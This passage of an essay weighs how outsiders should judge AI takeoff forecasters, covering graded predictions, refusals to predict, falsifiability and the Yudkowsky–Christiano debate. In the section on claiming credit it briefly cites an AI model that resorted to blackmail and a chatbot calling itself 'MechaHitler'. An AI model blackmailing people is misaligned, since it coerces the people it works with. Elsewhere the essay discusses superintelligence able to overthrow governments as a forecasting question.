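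Kokotajlo's result is impressive for a story he wrote before ChatGPT existed, but the grader spent only about an hour on it and relied mostly on intuition. Some of the predictions were vague, such as the claim that hype was building in 2022. The grader also multiplied correctness by difficulty to get a "smartness" score, which gives some credit for boldness but no penalty for bold predictions that turn out wrong. Someone who makes only the hardest kind of prediction and gets 30% right averages 3 points, while someone who makes only the easiest kind and is always right averages 2.

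*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes off during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts and estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software problems, would reach 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue came to about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

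The 65% depends on how they averaged. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, while the 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Progress on coding time horizons was either 66% or 104% of the predicted pace, because the graph they originally published contained an error and did not match their model.

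They judged the predictions made in words less strictly, and found most of them on pace. One of these was that companies would update their models "frequently". A reader had taken this to mean retraining every day or week, and objected that the scenario never defined the word.

Ajeya Cotra tried to avoid this problem by setting thresholds. In January 2026, she forecast whether AI would be able to do ten tasks by the end of the year, giving five easier tasks about an 80% chance each and five harder ones about 20%. She graded the forecasts in August on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). By the middle of that month, AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, playing a Pokémon game as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem in the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. Five tasks were still undone, including organising a wedding for 100 guests.

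The remaining three were unclear. AI could probably make a passable visual novel from a one-paragraph prompt, but the examples on sale had probably needed more human help. It seemed able to organise a child's birthday party, but nobody had documented it doing so. Cotra had also given a 20% chance that AI would write a paper from scratch that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue could publish. AI had by then settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people told her that it couldn't explain its results well enough to write such a paper. She judged that AI had beaten this forecast in spirit, because she had mostly been thinking of the mathematics, but her wording required a paper.

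Cotra did much more than most people to make her forecasts checkable, but a judge's rulings on these three unclear tasks could still move her score from superb to mediocre. Suppose that by the end of December AI also makes the short video on her easier list, but does none of the four harder tasks that were still undone in August. Her average Brier score is 0.04 if the judge resolves all three unclear tasks in her favour, and 0.22 if the judge resolves them all against her. A forecaster with her stated confidence should expect about 0.16.

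Her numerical forecasts leave less room for dispute. In January she had also predicted, on Planned Obsolescence, that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach $110 billion in December 2026, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. She gave similar ranges for METR's time horizon and two measures of public opinion. Cooke's method needs forecasts in this form, but more than four of them.

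### Visible and invisible errors

Anyone can now list seven wrong predictions by Kokotajlo, the *AI 2027* team's erroneous graph, and the tasks on which Cotra was too cautious, but no one can make such a list for a theorist who said only that AI would probably surprise people. An outsider who counts mistakes will therefore trust the wrong people, and theorists who notice this will learn to be vague.

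Scoring vague statements properly helps, but it can still favour people who make no predictions. Kokotajlo gave no probabilities for the events in his story, which he offered as one way things might go. If a grader treats each prediction as a 70% forecast and counts the ambiguous ones as half right, Kokotajlo's Brier score is 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 of someone who said nothing and got the 50% default. If the grader treats each as a 90% forecast, Kokotajlo's score is 0.27, which is worse than saying nothing. But many of his predictions were so detailed that hardly anyone else in 2021 would have given them a 50% chance, so the default credits the silent person with foresight he never showed.

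To compare the two more fairly, an outsider could ask the vague theorist's supporters and critics what his writings imply about each of Cotra's ten tasks. If their answers were spread evenly from 10% to 90%, he would score 0.25 + 0.8² / 12 = 0.30 on every task, whatever the outcome. Cotra would beat him even if the judge ruled against her on all three unclear tasks.

Specific forecasts are also useful when they are wrong. Because *AI 2027* gave dates and numbers, its authors could calculate how much their error would delay the takeoff they had predicted for 2027. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This delay may be too long, since Cotra found that AI was reaching her milestones for 2026 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.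 An outsider can use both findings to adjust her own expectations, even if she gives neither *AI 2027* nor Cotra extra weight on how abrupt takeoff will be.

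## Whether refusing to predict should lower credibility

Nobody can score a forecast that a theorist declined to make, but his refusal may still reveal something about him. How much it reveals depends on a ratio like the one Goldman used for agreement among experts:

P(refuses, if he is a good theorist) / P(refuses, if he is a poor one).

Suppose an outsider is 50% confident that a theorist is good. If 40% of good theorists and 80% of poor ones would refuse to predict, his refusal lowers her confidence to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or 33%. If both kinds refuse equally often, her confidence stays at 50%. If 70% of good theorists and 60% of poor ones refuse, it rises to 54%. Yudkowsky's critics and defenders disagree about these rates, which nobody has measured.

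If refusing to predict lowers a theorist's credibility, answering must raise it, even before anyone checks the answer. If 40% of good theorists and 80% of poor ones refuse, an outsider's confidence that a theorist is good rises to 75% when he gives a number. Suppose that, of the two theorists in the earlier examples, Christiano answers questions about the next few years and the one who gives fast takeoff a 95% probability refuses them all. If the outsider weights each man by her confidence in him, Christiano gets 69% of the weight, and her probability of fast takeoff falls from 64% to 52%. If instead 70% of good theorists and 60% of poor ones refuse, it rises to 68%.

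She shouldn't apply the ratio again for every question he turns down, because a theorist who declines three questions usually has one reason for declining all of them. At 40% and 80%, counting three refusals separately would lower her confidence in him from 50% to 11%.

The rates also depend on what she means by "good". A theorist who won't forecast next year's benchmarks may well be bad at forecasting benchmarks. If that skill is only weakly related to skill at predicting takeoff, good takeoff theorists will refuse such questions nearly as often as poor ones, and the ratio of the two rates will be close to 1.

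### Reading silence as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why listeners may assume the worst of someone who stays silent. For example, five theorists might have skill levels from 1 to 5, which each can easily prove. If listeners assume a silent theorist is average, a 3, then those at levels 4 and 5 gain by speaking up. The average of the remaining three is 2, so the theorist at level 3 speaks up too. That leaves an average of 1.5, so the theorist at level 2 also speaks up. Only the theorist at level 1 has no reason to speak, so listeners who follow this reasoning will take silence to mean a 1.

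The argument doesn't quite fit takeoff, because it assumes that a theorist can prove his skill immediately and that listeners know he has forecasts to prove it with. A takeoff forecast may take years to check, and a poor theorist can make one as easily as a good one. Listeners also can't tell whether a silent theorist is withholding near-term forecasts or has none.

Suppose that half the theorists at every level have views that don't yield near-term forecasts. Those at levels 1 and 2 who could forecast will now keep quiet and hide among them, while those at level 3 and above who can forecast will do so. Silence still lowers the listener's estimate from 3, but only to the silent group's average of about 2.6, rather than to 1 as in the original argument.

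Real audiences tend to be too lenient about silence even when the economists' assumptions hold. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple game in which one player had private information and chose whether to disclose it to another. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, as the theory predicts. But many of the uninformed players weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. The informed players were right, on average, about how the others would react, and how much they withheld depended strongly on the reaction they expected.

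Readers of takeoff theory get almost no feedback, so they are probably too forgiving when a theorist stays silent on a question he could easily have answered. A theorist with devoted readers also has less to lose by refusing to predict, whether he is a good theorist or a bad one.

Christiano's demand that critics of a forecasting method compare it with a better one has a simpler basis than the economists' argument. Saying that people who extrapolate trends keep getting surprised implies that someone else is surprised less. A theorist who makes that claim and then declines to compare forecasts has withheld the only evidence that could support it.

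The alignment researcher Alex Turner went further, concluding from the 2021 search for bets that Yudkowsky didn't make predictions because he had no advantage to show. When a defender pointed out how many hours Yudkowsky had spent looking for a bet, Turner replied that rewarding people for trying amounts to rewarding them for appearing to try. He contrasted Yudkowsky's theories with one of his own about how training shapes an AI's values, which he had once stopped believing because of a single experimental result, until he noticed that he had read the data backwards.

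Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, drew a similar complaint. The book argues that AIs built with anything like current methods will end up with alien aims and kill everyone. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) calls this theory functionally unfalsifiable if it makes testable predictions only about future superintelligent AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI's friendly behaviour is weak evidence about its aims, because companies train it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, a co-worker's sharing home-made cookies would be weak evidence of good intentions, because a poisoner would also share food.

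All three worked at a company and say its critics claimed its work would destroy the world, so they had a commercial reason to want the book to be wrong. Their complaint is more about AI's aims than the speed of takeoff, but it applies just as well to a theory of takeoff that is consistent with anything that happens before takeoff begins.

### Knowing the destination but not the path

Yudkowsky's main defence is that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. One can use physics to predict that people will someday send a probe to the Moon, without knowing when, or what rockets will be able to do in five years. He and Soares call predictions of the first kind easy calls and the second kind hard calls. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, considers this one of the strongest passages in their book and quotes two of its examples. We can predict that a particular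 lottery ticket will almost certainly lose without knowing which numbers will come up, and that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water without knowing where each molecule will end up.

We can predict an outcome without knowing the path to it when nearly every path leads there. A lottery ticket, for example, will almost certainly lose whatever its numbers are. This gives a theorist a good reason to withhold a date for human-level AI while remaining confident that such AI will come.

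But Christiano and most others who expect a slow takeoff agree with Yudkowsky about the destination. The speed of takeoff is part of the path, so if Yudkowsky can't predict the path, he shouldn't be confident that takeoff will be fast.

He could answer that abruptness is sometimes an easy call too. Someone who puts a kettle on a stove of unknown strength can't say when the water will boil, but knows that it will heat up steadily and then start to boil. A commenter on the 2021 discussions used this example, and sketched a simple model in which AI improves at a rate of

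c + r × (its current quality),

where c is the contribution of human researchers and r measures how effectively AI improves itself. Progress first looks like a straight line and later turns into an exponential curve. Start from zero with c at 1 a year, and compare r = 0.1 with r = 0.2. After one year, quality is 1.05 in the first case and 1.11 in the second, which would be hard to tell apart with noisy measurements. After 30 years, it is 191 and 2,012.

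This helps Yudkowsky, because theories can agree about next year even if they disagree enormously about the eventual outcome. But the two cases differ sooner in a measurable way. AI contributes as much to its own improvement as humans do after about seven years in the first case and three and a half in the second. A theorist with such a model should be able to say how the pace will change as AI takes over more of the work. Christiano did so in 2021, when he expected the efficiency of AI research to double about once a year while humans did the work and about every six months once AI did most of it.

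*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the book's website, adds the example of Leo Szilard, the first physicist to predict nuclear chain reactions. When he wrote to warn the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939, he couldn't have said that the first one would be ready to test in six years. That is a fair excuse for not giving a date. But Szilard could test one consequence of his theory at once. A chain reaction requires that uranium atoms release extra neutrons when they split, and he and a colleague had looked for those neutrons in a laboratory months before the letter and found them.

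Yudkowsky could also forecast how unpredictable the path will be. He expects more sudden jumps than Christiano does, and in 2021 Christiano proposed picking some trends and giving a probability that each would break. Suppose they had picked ten unrelated trends, and Christiano had given each a 10% chance of breaking within a year while Yudkowsky gave each 30%. If three broke, the result would favour Yudkowsky by

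(0.3 / 0.1)³ × (0.7 / 0.9)⁷ ≈ 4.6,

which would raise him from half the weight to 82%. If only one broke, he would fall to 24%. Neither man would have needed to know which trends would break. In practice the trends would be partly related, so the weights should move less than this.

Yudkowsky instead wanted Christiano to publish a long list of things that smooth progress implied, so that Yudkowsky could bet against the list as a whole. His defender thought this was reasonable for someone who expects the future to be harder to predict. Turner objected that only Christiano would have had to commit himself, while Yudkowsky judged him against an unstated standard. Turner is right if the list has no odds, but adding them would make the arrangement much like the bet on ten trends, and the destination defence is no reason to refuse it.

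Yudkowsky did volunteer one forecast about the path. He guessed that a model the size of GPT-3 should be able to translate between Chinese and English like a native speaker once researchers worked out how to train it, but he wouldn't say when. The guess shows that his picture of AI leads to some predictions about particular systems. But because Christiano said this result wouldn't surprise him either, the forecast couldn't help an outsider choose between them.

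### Other reasons for declining

Yudkowsky has also said that AI timelines are already hard to think about, and that switching to probabilities makes it harder because people naturally think in terms of how surprised they would feel. Bensinger adds that it is hard to turn an unstable, wordless sense of what is likely into a list of numbers without being swayed by the wording of the questions.

This may well be true of some people, and the Good Judgment Project's results don't refute it, since its forecasters had all agreed to work with numbers. But someone who thinks in degrees of surprise can still make comparisons. He can say whether a sudden jump in AI revenue would surprise him more than a coin landing heads three times in a row, a one-in-eight chance. A few such comparisons would narrow his view to a useful range, whether the question was about dates or about next year. The excuse is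 also harder to accept from someone who tells the public that extinction is nearly certain, because near-certainty is already close to a number.

Secrecy is a better excuse, but it covers few questions. If a theorist thinks he knows a quick route to AGI, describing it could help somebody build AGI sooner. Bensinger thinks it obvious that people shouldn't discuss the fastest route in public. But he thinks it is basically fine to say when one expects AGI, or a particular kind of system on the way to it, because a date reveals little about the method. So secrecy can excuse silence about questions such as which new design will outperform today's, but mostly not about dates, the one subject on which the destination defence is strong.

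Even when publishing a forecast would be dangerous, a theorist could publish a cryptographic hash of the text and reveal the text once the danger had passed. Anyone could then confirm that he hadn't changed it. He would also have to publish how many forecasts he had sealed, because otherwise he could write a hundred and reveal only the ten that came true.

Bensinger's broader defence is that a healthy field should contain many reasonable people who make incompatible claims based on their own models of AI. He says it would be nice if others could test all these models quickly, but they can't, and people who consider only what they can test will miss most of what matters. He points out that people do nearly all their reasoning by checking how well an idea fits what they already know, so a person who trusted only predictions written down in advance would have to throw away a lifetime of knowledge.

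That is a good defence of having and working on an untested model, but it isn't a reason to defer to the person who has it, and Bensinger doesn't offer it as one. He says that a listener who doesn't share the model, and hasn't heard an argument that persuades her, can reasonably decline to believe it. An outsider can accept all of this, not lower the theorist's credibility for refusing to predict, and still give his views no extra weight.

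Some people decline to predict because they think the numbers would mislead. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. There are no past cases to count, there is no established theory to calculate from as there is for asteroid strikes, and forecasters haven't shown any skill at such questions. A careful expert who accepts this might refuse to give a figure when a careless one would say 20%. Good theorists would then refuse more often than poor ones, as in the case where refusal raises the outsider's confidence to 54%.

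The argument is strongest for extinction and takeoff, and fairly strong for the date of AGI. It doesn't excuse refusing to forecast next year's benchmark scores or company revenue, since those are the questions where forecasters can demonstrate skill. It also counts against saying in words that something is almost certain. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect AI's effects to spread over decades, much as electricity's did. An outsider who penalized every refusal to give numbers would penalize people on both sides of the takeoff dispute.

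### Predictions that a charlatan can make

Requiring everyone to make predictions that could turn out false doesn't expose poor theorists who are willing to game the test, as Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) prove in *Falsifiability*. In their opening example, Alice wants to know what is in an urn of balls that have, say, ten possible colours. Bob claims to have looked inside. If he says that any colour might come up, no draw can prove him wrong, so Alice insists that he name a colour as impossible. Suppose she pays him $15 for his theory and fines him $100 if she draws the colour he ruled out.

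If Bob has seen the urn, he rules out the least common colour. Alice has at most a one in ten chance of drawing it, so he expects to lose at most $10 in fines and come out at least $5 ahead. If he has never seen the urn, he picks a colour at random. Whatever the urn contains, the chance that Alice draws that colour is one in ten, so he expects to come out $5 ahead. Alice could deter a Bob who hasn't seen the urn by raising the fine above $150, but if the colours are equally common, that would also deter a Bob who has.

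More data doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Bob has to predict an endless series of coin tosses. He writes down a random pattern of ten heads and tails and predicts that the first ten tosses won't match it. He does the same with a random pattern for the next 20 tosses, then the next 30, and so on. Some future sequence could always refute him, so his theory is falsifiable in the philosopher Karl Popper's sense. But the chance that any of his patterns ever comes up is less than one in a thousand, however the coin behaves. Olszewski and Sandroni show that an ignorant expert can make this chance as small as he likes, so even an enormous fine for being refuted won't deter him.

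A takeoff theorist could do much the same by predicting that many unlikely things won't happen. So weak theorists have less need to refuse to predict than the critics suppose, and a refusal rate of 80% among them may be too high. Raising someone to 75% just for giving a number also looks too generous.

The proof works only if Bob can choose what to rule out and Alice has nobody to compare him with. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in 2008 that if one of two experts is informed, a simple comparison of their forecasts can identify which. This supports Christiano's demand for a comparison over the more common demand for a falsifiable prediction. A comparison helps less if neither theorist knows how takeoff will go.

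Olszewski and Sandroni also found that contracts that only reward an expert when events fit his theory can't separate the informed from the ignorant, but some contracts that penalise him when it fails can. In their example, the expert has a theory about the colour of swans. Alice pays him a little in advance and uses his theory to choose a number of white swans. He pays a penalty if she sees at least that many in a row and then one of another colour. She makes the number large enough that, according to his theory, this is very unlikely. An informed expert is unlikely to incur the penalty, but an ignorant one can't choose his theory, even at random, in a way that protects him against every possible run of swans.

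The contract deters the ignorant expert only because Olszewski and Sandroni assume that he judges each offer by its worst possible outcome, and few boastful theorists are that cautious. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) are more hopeful about ordinary falsifiability, arguing that it can expose worthless theories if an informed expert can gather more information.

### Why informed experts stay vague

Good theorists may have reasons to avoid exact forecasts. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Professional advice*, model an expert who cares only about seeming well informed. The expert privately receives a signal between −1 and 1, whose sign indicates which way the truth lies and whose size indicates how strongly. Better experts receive more reliable signals. After the expert makes a report, the audience learns the truth and uses it to revise its opinion of the expert.

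Suppose the audience believes whatever signal the expert reports. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the gain in reputation from reporting a signal m when the truth is x can be written as

m × x / (1 + m × x × a),

where a is the ability, between 0 and 1, that the audience expected beforehand. Say there are two possible truths, 1 and −1, everyone thinks 1 is 80% likely, and a is 0.5. An expert whose signal is 0 has learned nothing, and an honest report earns nothing. If he claims a signal of 0.67, he gains 0.5 when the truth is 1 and loses 1 when it is −1. On average he gains 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1, or 0.2. He does better by pretending to have found evidence for what everyone already believes.

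The audience can work this out too, so it stops taking exact reports at face value. In the end, the expert can get across at most two messages, in effect "higher" and "lower", so the audience learns the direction of his evidence but not its strength. If people are already nearly sure of the answer, the audience can't learn even the direction.

Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that experts don't know how good they are, but they find in a companion paper, *Reputational Cheap Talk* (2006), that the results also hold when experts have private information about their own accuracy. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory version of the game, misreporting was widespread even when honesty could have been a stable strategy.

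The model can explain why a theorist says that takeoff will probably be fast without giving a probability, but not why a theorist would refuse to answer at all. Good and poor experts in the model are equally vague, so vagueness alone shouldn't lower a theorist's credibility. The model also gives outsiders reason to distrust numbers they get by pressing for them. A theorist whose readers already expect a fast takeoff can gain by overstating his evidence for it, and one whose readers expect a slow takeoff can gain by overstating his evidence for a slow one.

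In the model, the expert's audience always learns the truth in time to judge him, but a takeoff theorist may reasonably expect that nobody will grade his answer until it no longer matters. That weakens his motive to protect himself against being wrong and leaves him free to say whatever impresses people now, or to say nothing if that impresses them more.

### Declining, boasting and taking credit

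People who argue about Yudkowsky's refusals to predict often fail to distinguish three things that deserve different treatment: declining to predict, declining while claiming to foresee things better than others, and claiming credit after the event.

A theorist who simply declines to predict should lose little credibility. Good theorists have several respectable reasons to decline, and poor ones can often protect their credibility by making safe predictions instead. Good and poor theorists seem to refuse to give dates at roughly equal rates, so a refusal would leave the outsider's probability of fast takeoff close to 64%. She might lower her confidence a little if the theorist also refuses to answer questions about the next year or two that his theory bears on.

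Refusing to predict should lower a theorist's credibility more if he also claims superior foresight. In the example with five levels of skill, silence counted only slightly against someone because half the theorists had no forecasts to reveal. A theorist who says he sees further than his rivals implies that he isn't in that half. If he then won't compare forecasts, the economists' original argument applies to him much more strongly, and refusal rates like 40% and 80% become plausible.

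People disagree about whether Yudkowsky has done this. Bensinger says that Yudkowsky has never claimed to be unusually good at timing advances in narrow AI, and that he criticises other people's methods without claiming secret knowledge of his own. The book's website also disclaims being able to say when dangerous AI will arrive. But Christiano read the earlier writings as repeatedly claiming that Yudkowsky predicts better than other people and that they should therefore dismiss certain arguments. Christiano seems right about the remarks on who was surprised by AlphaGo and GPT-3. An outsider can reasonably apply the penalty to those remarks without applying it to everything Yudkowsky has declined to forecast.

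Claiming credit afterwards calls for a different response. If a theorist would have said "this is what I expected" whatever happened, his saying it is no evidence, and the outsider can ignore it. In one dispute of this kind, Yudkowsky and Soares list six episodes, including an AI model that resorted to blackmail and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler", and say they look just like what their theory of alien drives predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and antisemitism are distinctly human, so the same episodes fit a theory of human drives better. Neither side had published odds on such episodes beforehand, so an outsider has no good way to credit either one.

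Some late claims of credit are partly fair. Yudkowsky had said that the forecasting website Metaculus put the date for AGI too late, and its forecast later moved from 2052 to 2035. Bensinger first wrote that Yudkowsky deserved no public credit because he hadn't clearly said this in advance, then corrected himself on finding that Yudkowsky more or less had. But Yudkowsky had named only a direction, and if the forecast was about equally likely to move either way, getting that right is worth at most one bit of evidence, and less if he wasn't certain. Bensinger made only a small adjustment in Yudkowsky's favour, which seems about right. A gradualist who picks a smooth measure after a surprise and says it was the one that mattered deserves no more credit than that.

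Other theorists on both sides have shown that it is possible to give numbers. Ege Erdil, one of the three people who called Yudkowsky's theory unfalsifiable, debated Daniel Kokotajlo a year later on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel 2026). Erdil gave around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. He also expected that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online shop for video games, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

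On the podcast eleven days earlier, Christiano had given a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

Kokotajlo's answer matters most here because he expects a very rapid takeoff and still gives probabilities and dates, which shows that the fast-takeoff view doesn't require refusing to predict. This doesn't show that Kokotajlo or Erdil understands takeoff better than Yudkowsky, since a charlatan could have produced numbers too. Their numbers are valuable because the outcome can now lower either man's credibility. If we take the probability of the explosion coming before 2029 as 50% for Kokotajlo and 20% for Erdil, an outsider who began by giving them equal weight would give Kokotajlo 71% if it does and Erdil 62% if it doesn't.

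They would still have to agree on which event they meant. In the debate, Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that within three years, or by November 2029, there would be a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software on a fixed stock of computing power. An explosion in the summer of 2029 would fall within Erdil's period but after the deadline in Patel's summary.

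## Judging the arguments instead of the people

An outsider who fully understood the arguments about takeoff could ignore who made them. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, explains why with the example of a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night would put the chance of slippery pavement at 9%. If they learn that the sprinkler is on, they would raise it to 90%, and the fact that it is night would no longer affect their estimate, because night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler.

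Yudkowsky thinks authority works in the same way. True claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and experts come to believe the claims because of those arguments. An expert's belief is therefore a clue to arguments the outsider hasn't seen. Once she has seen them, the clue is redundant:

P(claim is true | argument and expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument).

A famous geologist's unsupported claim about rocks deserves far more trust than a teenage delinquent's. But if both make equally good technical arguments, and the references check out, the geologist deserves at most slightly more trust.

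This holds only if the outsider can follow the whole argument and the expert has given all of it. Yudkowsky adds that a good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence, and that judging a step in the argument may take decades of experience. A commenter he addresses as Robin, presumably Hanson, replied that people rarely make full technical cases to audiences who can follow them, and often present only a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought people usually trust authority too much when they can partly judge an argument.

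An outsider who judges an argument for herself still has to rely on the theorist for the steps she can't judge. Suppose an argument has five independent steps. She confirms three and relies on a theorist for the other two, believing he is 70% likely to be right about each. The chance that the whole argument holds is then 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. If she puts his reliability at 90%, it is 81%. Her estimate depends entirely on how reliable she thinks he is, even though she has checked more than half the steps herself.

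### Following an argument and watching a debate

Goldman says a novice is directly justified in believing a conclusion when she believes it because she has good reason to accept the premises and can see that they support it. In indirect justification, she notices which expert answers objections better, infers that this expert knows more, and from that infers that the expert's conclusion is probably right.

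A novice can infer from who won a debate who knows more, and from that who is probably right, but each inference loses information. Suppose two theorists disagree on a yes-or-no question, and the more knowledgeable one wins 60% of such debates and is right 60% of the time whether or not he wins. The winner is then right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), so a novice who started at even odds has learned almost nothing from the debate.

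The 60% for winning may be too high, because the winner may just be the better debater. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks novices can't tell debating skill from expertise. He expects well-prepared debaters to outshine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too. One of his examples is climate change, where both sides seem to laypeople to have good replies.

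Levy also doubts that novices can use such signs to correct misplaced trust. Using them properly takes expertise, so in practice novices extend their existing trust to new people and claims, as in Nguyen's runaway echo chambers.

### When every argument is convincing

Scott Alexander describes a worse problem in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, a pseudohistorian who rewrote ancient history, and found him obviously right. He then read the rebuttals and found those obviously right, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who were nearly as persuasive but contradicted one another. They couldn't all be correct, so he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history.

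If unsound arguments convince an outsider as often as sound ones do, being convinced is no evidence, and she should keep her original opinion. She can roughly estimate how well she tells them apart by reading skilled advocates on questions that already have answers. If 90% of sound arguments and 80% of unsound ones convince her, being convinced should raise her confidence from 50% to only 53%. If just 30% of unsound ones convince her, her confidence should rise to 75%.

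Alexander applies this only to notoriously deceptive kinds of argument in fields he knows little about. He is also glad that some people never learn the lesson, because they are the ones who can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong. In ancient history, he resolved the problem by believing the archaeology professors. Takeoff has no equivalent profession, so an outsider who ignores the arguments has to rely on her first impression or a weighted average of the theorists' views, and she was trying to find the right weights in the first place.

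The exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano persuaded people. Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that the probability of a slow takeoff on Metaculus fell by about 4% after the exchange, to 69%. The median answer in a reader survey rose from 5 to 7, on a scale from 1 (strong agreement with Christiano) to 9 (strong agreement with Yudkowsky). These shifts are evidence about takeoff only if sound arguments persuade those readers more easily than unsound ones, and nobody has measured that.

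### One exchange, step by step

An outsider can still learn from the arguments by examining their claims separately. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of a transformative AI will come first and will already have large effects. Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section in September 2021, and the two then discussed it in a conversation published as a transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). The table lists the main claims.

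| Claim | Made by | What it takes to check |
|---|---|---|
| Before an extremely intelligent AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one | Christiano | Common sense |
| The slightly worse AI will have nearly as large an effect | Christiano | A search for counterexamples, then history |
| It will come years earlier, not days | Christiano | Technical judgement |
| Some inventions do little until they work | Yudkowsky | History |
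| Humans leapt ahead of chimpanzees because evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness, as AI developers do | Christiano | Technical judgement |
| Self-improvement has a threshold, like a nuclear chain reaction | Yudkowsky | Arithmetic for the reaction, technical judgement for AI |

Yudkowsky accepts the first claim but thinks it establishes very little. He notes that an almost critical nuclear pile existed in Chicago an hour before the first critical one. He offers two counterexamples to the second claim. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of what he calls humans' "brain tech" but far less than 10% of humans' effect on the world. No cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas did 10% as many transactions a year earlier.

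A layperson can see that these examples disprove the rule that nearly the same technology always has nearly the same effect. But Christiano claims only that a slow takeoff is likely, so to judge that claim the reader also needs to know how often such exceptions occur.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that each clearly added more than a century of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, using a looser count, found jumps of that size in 15 of 38 trends. Large jumps happen, but these figures overstate how common they are because the researchers looked for technologies that might have jumped.

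Jumps measured in years of earlier progress are also hard to apply to AI, because a century-sized jump in a slow field may be much smaller than a three-year jump in AI. If a technology had been improving by 0.1% a year, a sudden gain of 10.5% would count as a century of progress. If its performance had been doubling every year, a tenfold jump would count as only three years and four months.

Even Yudkowsky's best example, nuclear weapons, depends on the choice of measure. AI Impacts, in *AI Timelines*, puts them about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in explosive power per kilogram, but says they don't clearly represent progress in cost-effectiveness. Bitcoin is a weaker example than it looks, because a fast takeoff requires sudden effects as well as an invention that suddenly starts working. Bitcoin's design may have had no useful predecessor, but cryptocurrency was still small and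 hard to use in 2010, and its effect on the economy grew over years.

Christiano's reply about chimpanzees is harder for an outsider to judge. He says that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so a small change could produce a large gain in those skills. He expects that AI developers, who do look for such gains, will find them early. Yudkowsky answers that Christiano is explaining away the best evidence about intelligence and then going back to assuming smooth progress. He thinks humans show that a small change to some possible designs adds many abilities at once. An outsider can understand both arguments, but to choose between them she would need to know whether AI developers will find such a design before weaker ones have transformed the economy.

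She can check slightly more of the chain reaction argument. In a nuclear pile, each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the multiplication factor is the ratio of each generation's size to the previous one's. Yudkowsky points out the huge difference between factors of 0.999 and 1.001. After 10,000 generations, the first leaves less than 0.005% of the neutrons, and the second multiplies them about 22,000 times. Smooth improvement in the pile therefore changes its behavior abruptly when the factor passes 1.

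But at a factor of 1.001, the number of neutrons takes about 700 generations to double. That is quick in a pile, where generations last a fraction of a second. If each round of AI self-improvement took three months and brought the same gain, doubling would take over 170 years. A threshold doesn't make takeoff fast unless the rounds are short or the gains large, and we can't learn from the analogy whether they will be. Alexander also couldn't see what corresponds to the loss of neutrons, since an AI that keeps making itself smarter is above the threshold however slowly it does so.

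A careful outsider has good reason not to be nearly certain of either view. Yudkowsky has shown that smooth inputs can have abrupt effects, and Christiano has given a reason why commercial AI might differ from the most striking example. If she puts fast takeoff at 50% and gives her own opinion the same weight as each theorist's, the average of 64% from the earlier examples becomes 59%.

### When informed people argue for months

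Debate among better-informed people may not show an outsider which case is stronger. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament paid participants for persuading one another, but few changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%.

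Some participants blamed the format. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. Another said he had changed his mind in many good conversations but couldn't recall doing so in a comment thread. Others mentioned that people dropped out and that working in teams may have encouraged stubbornness.

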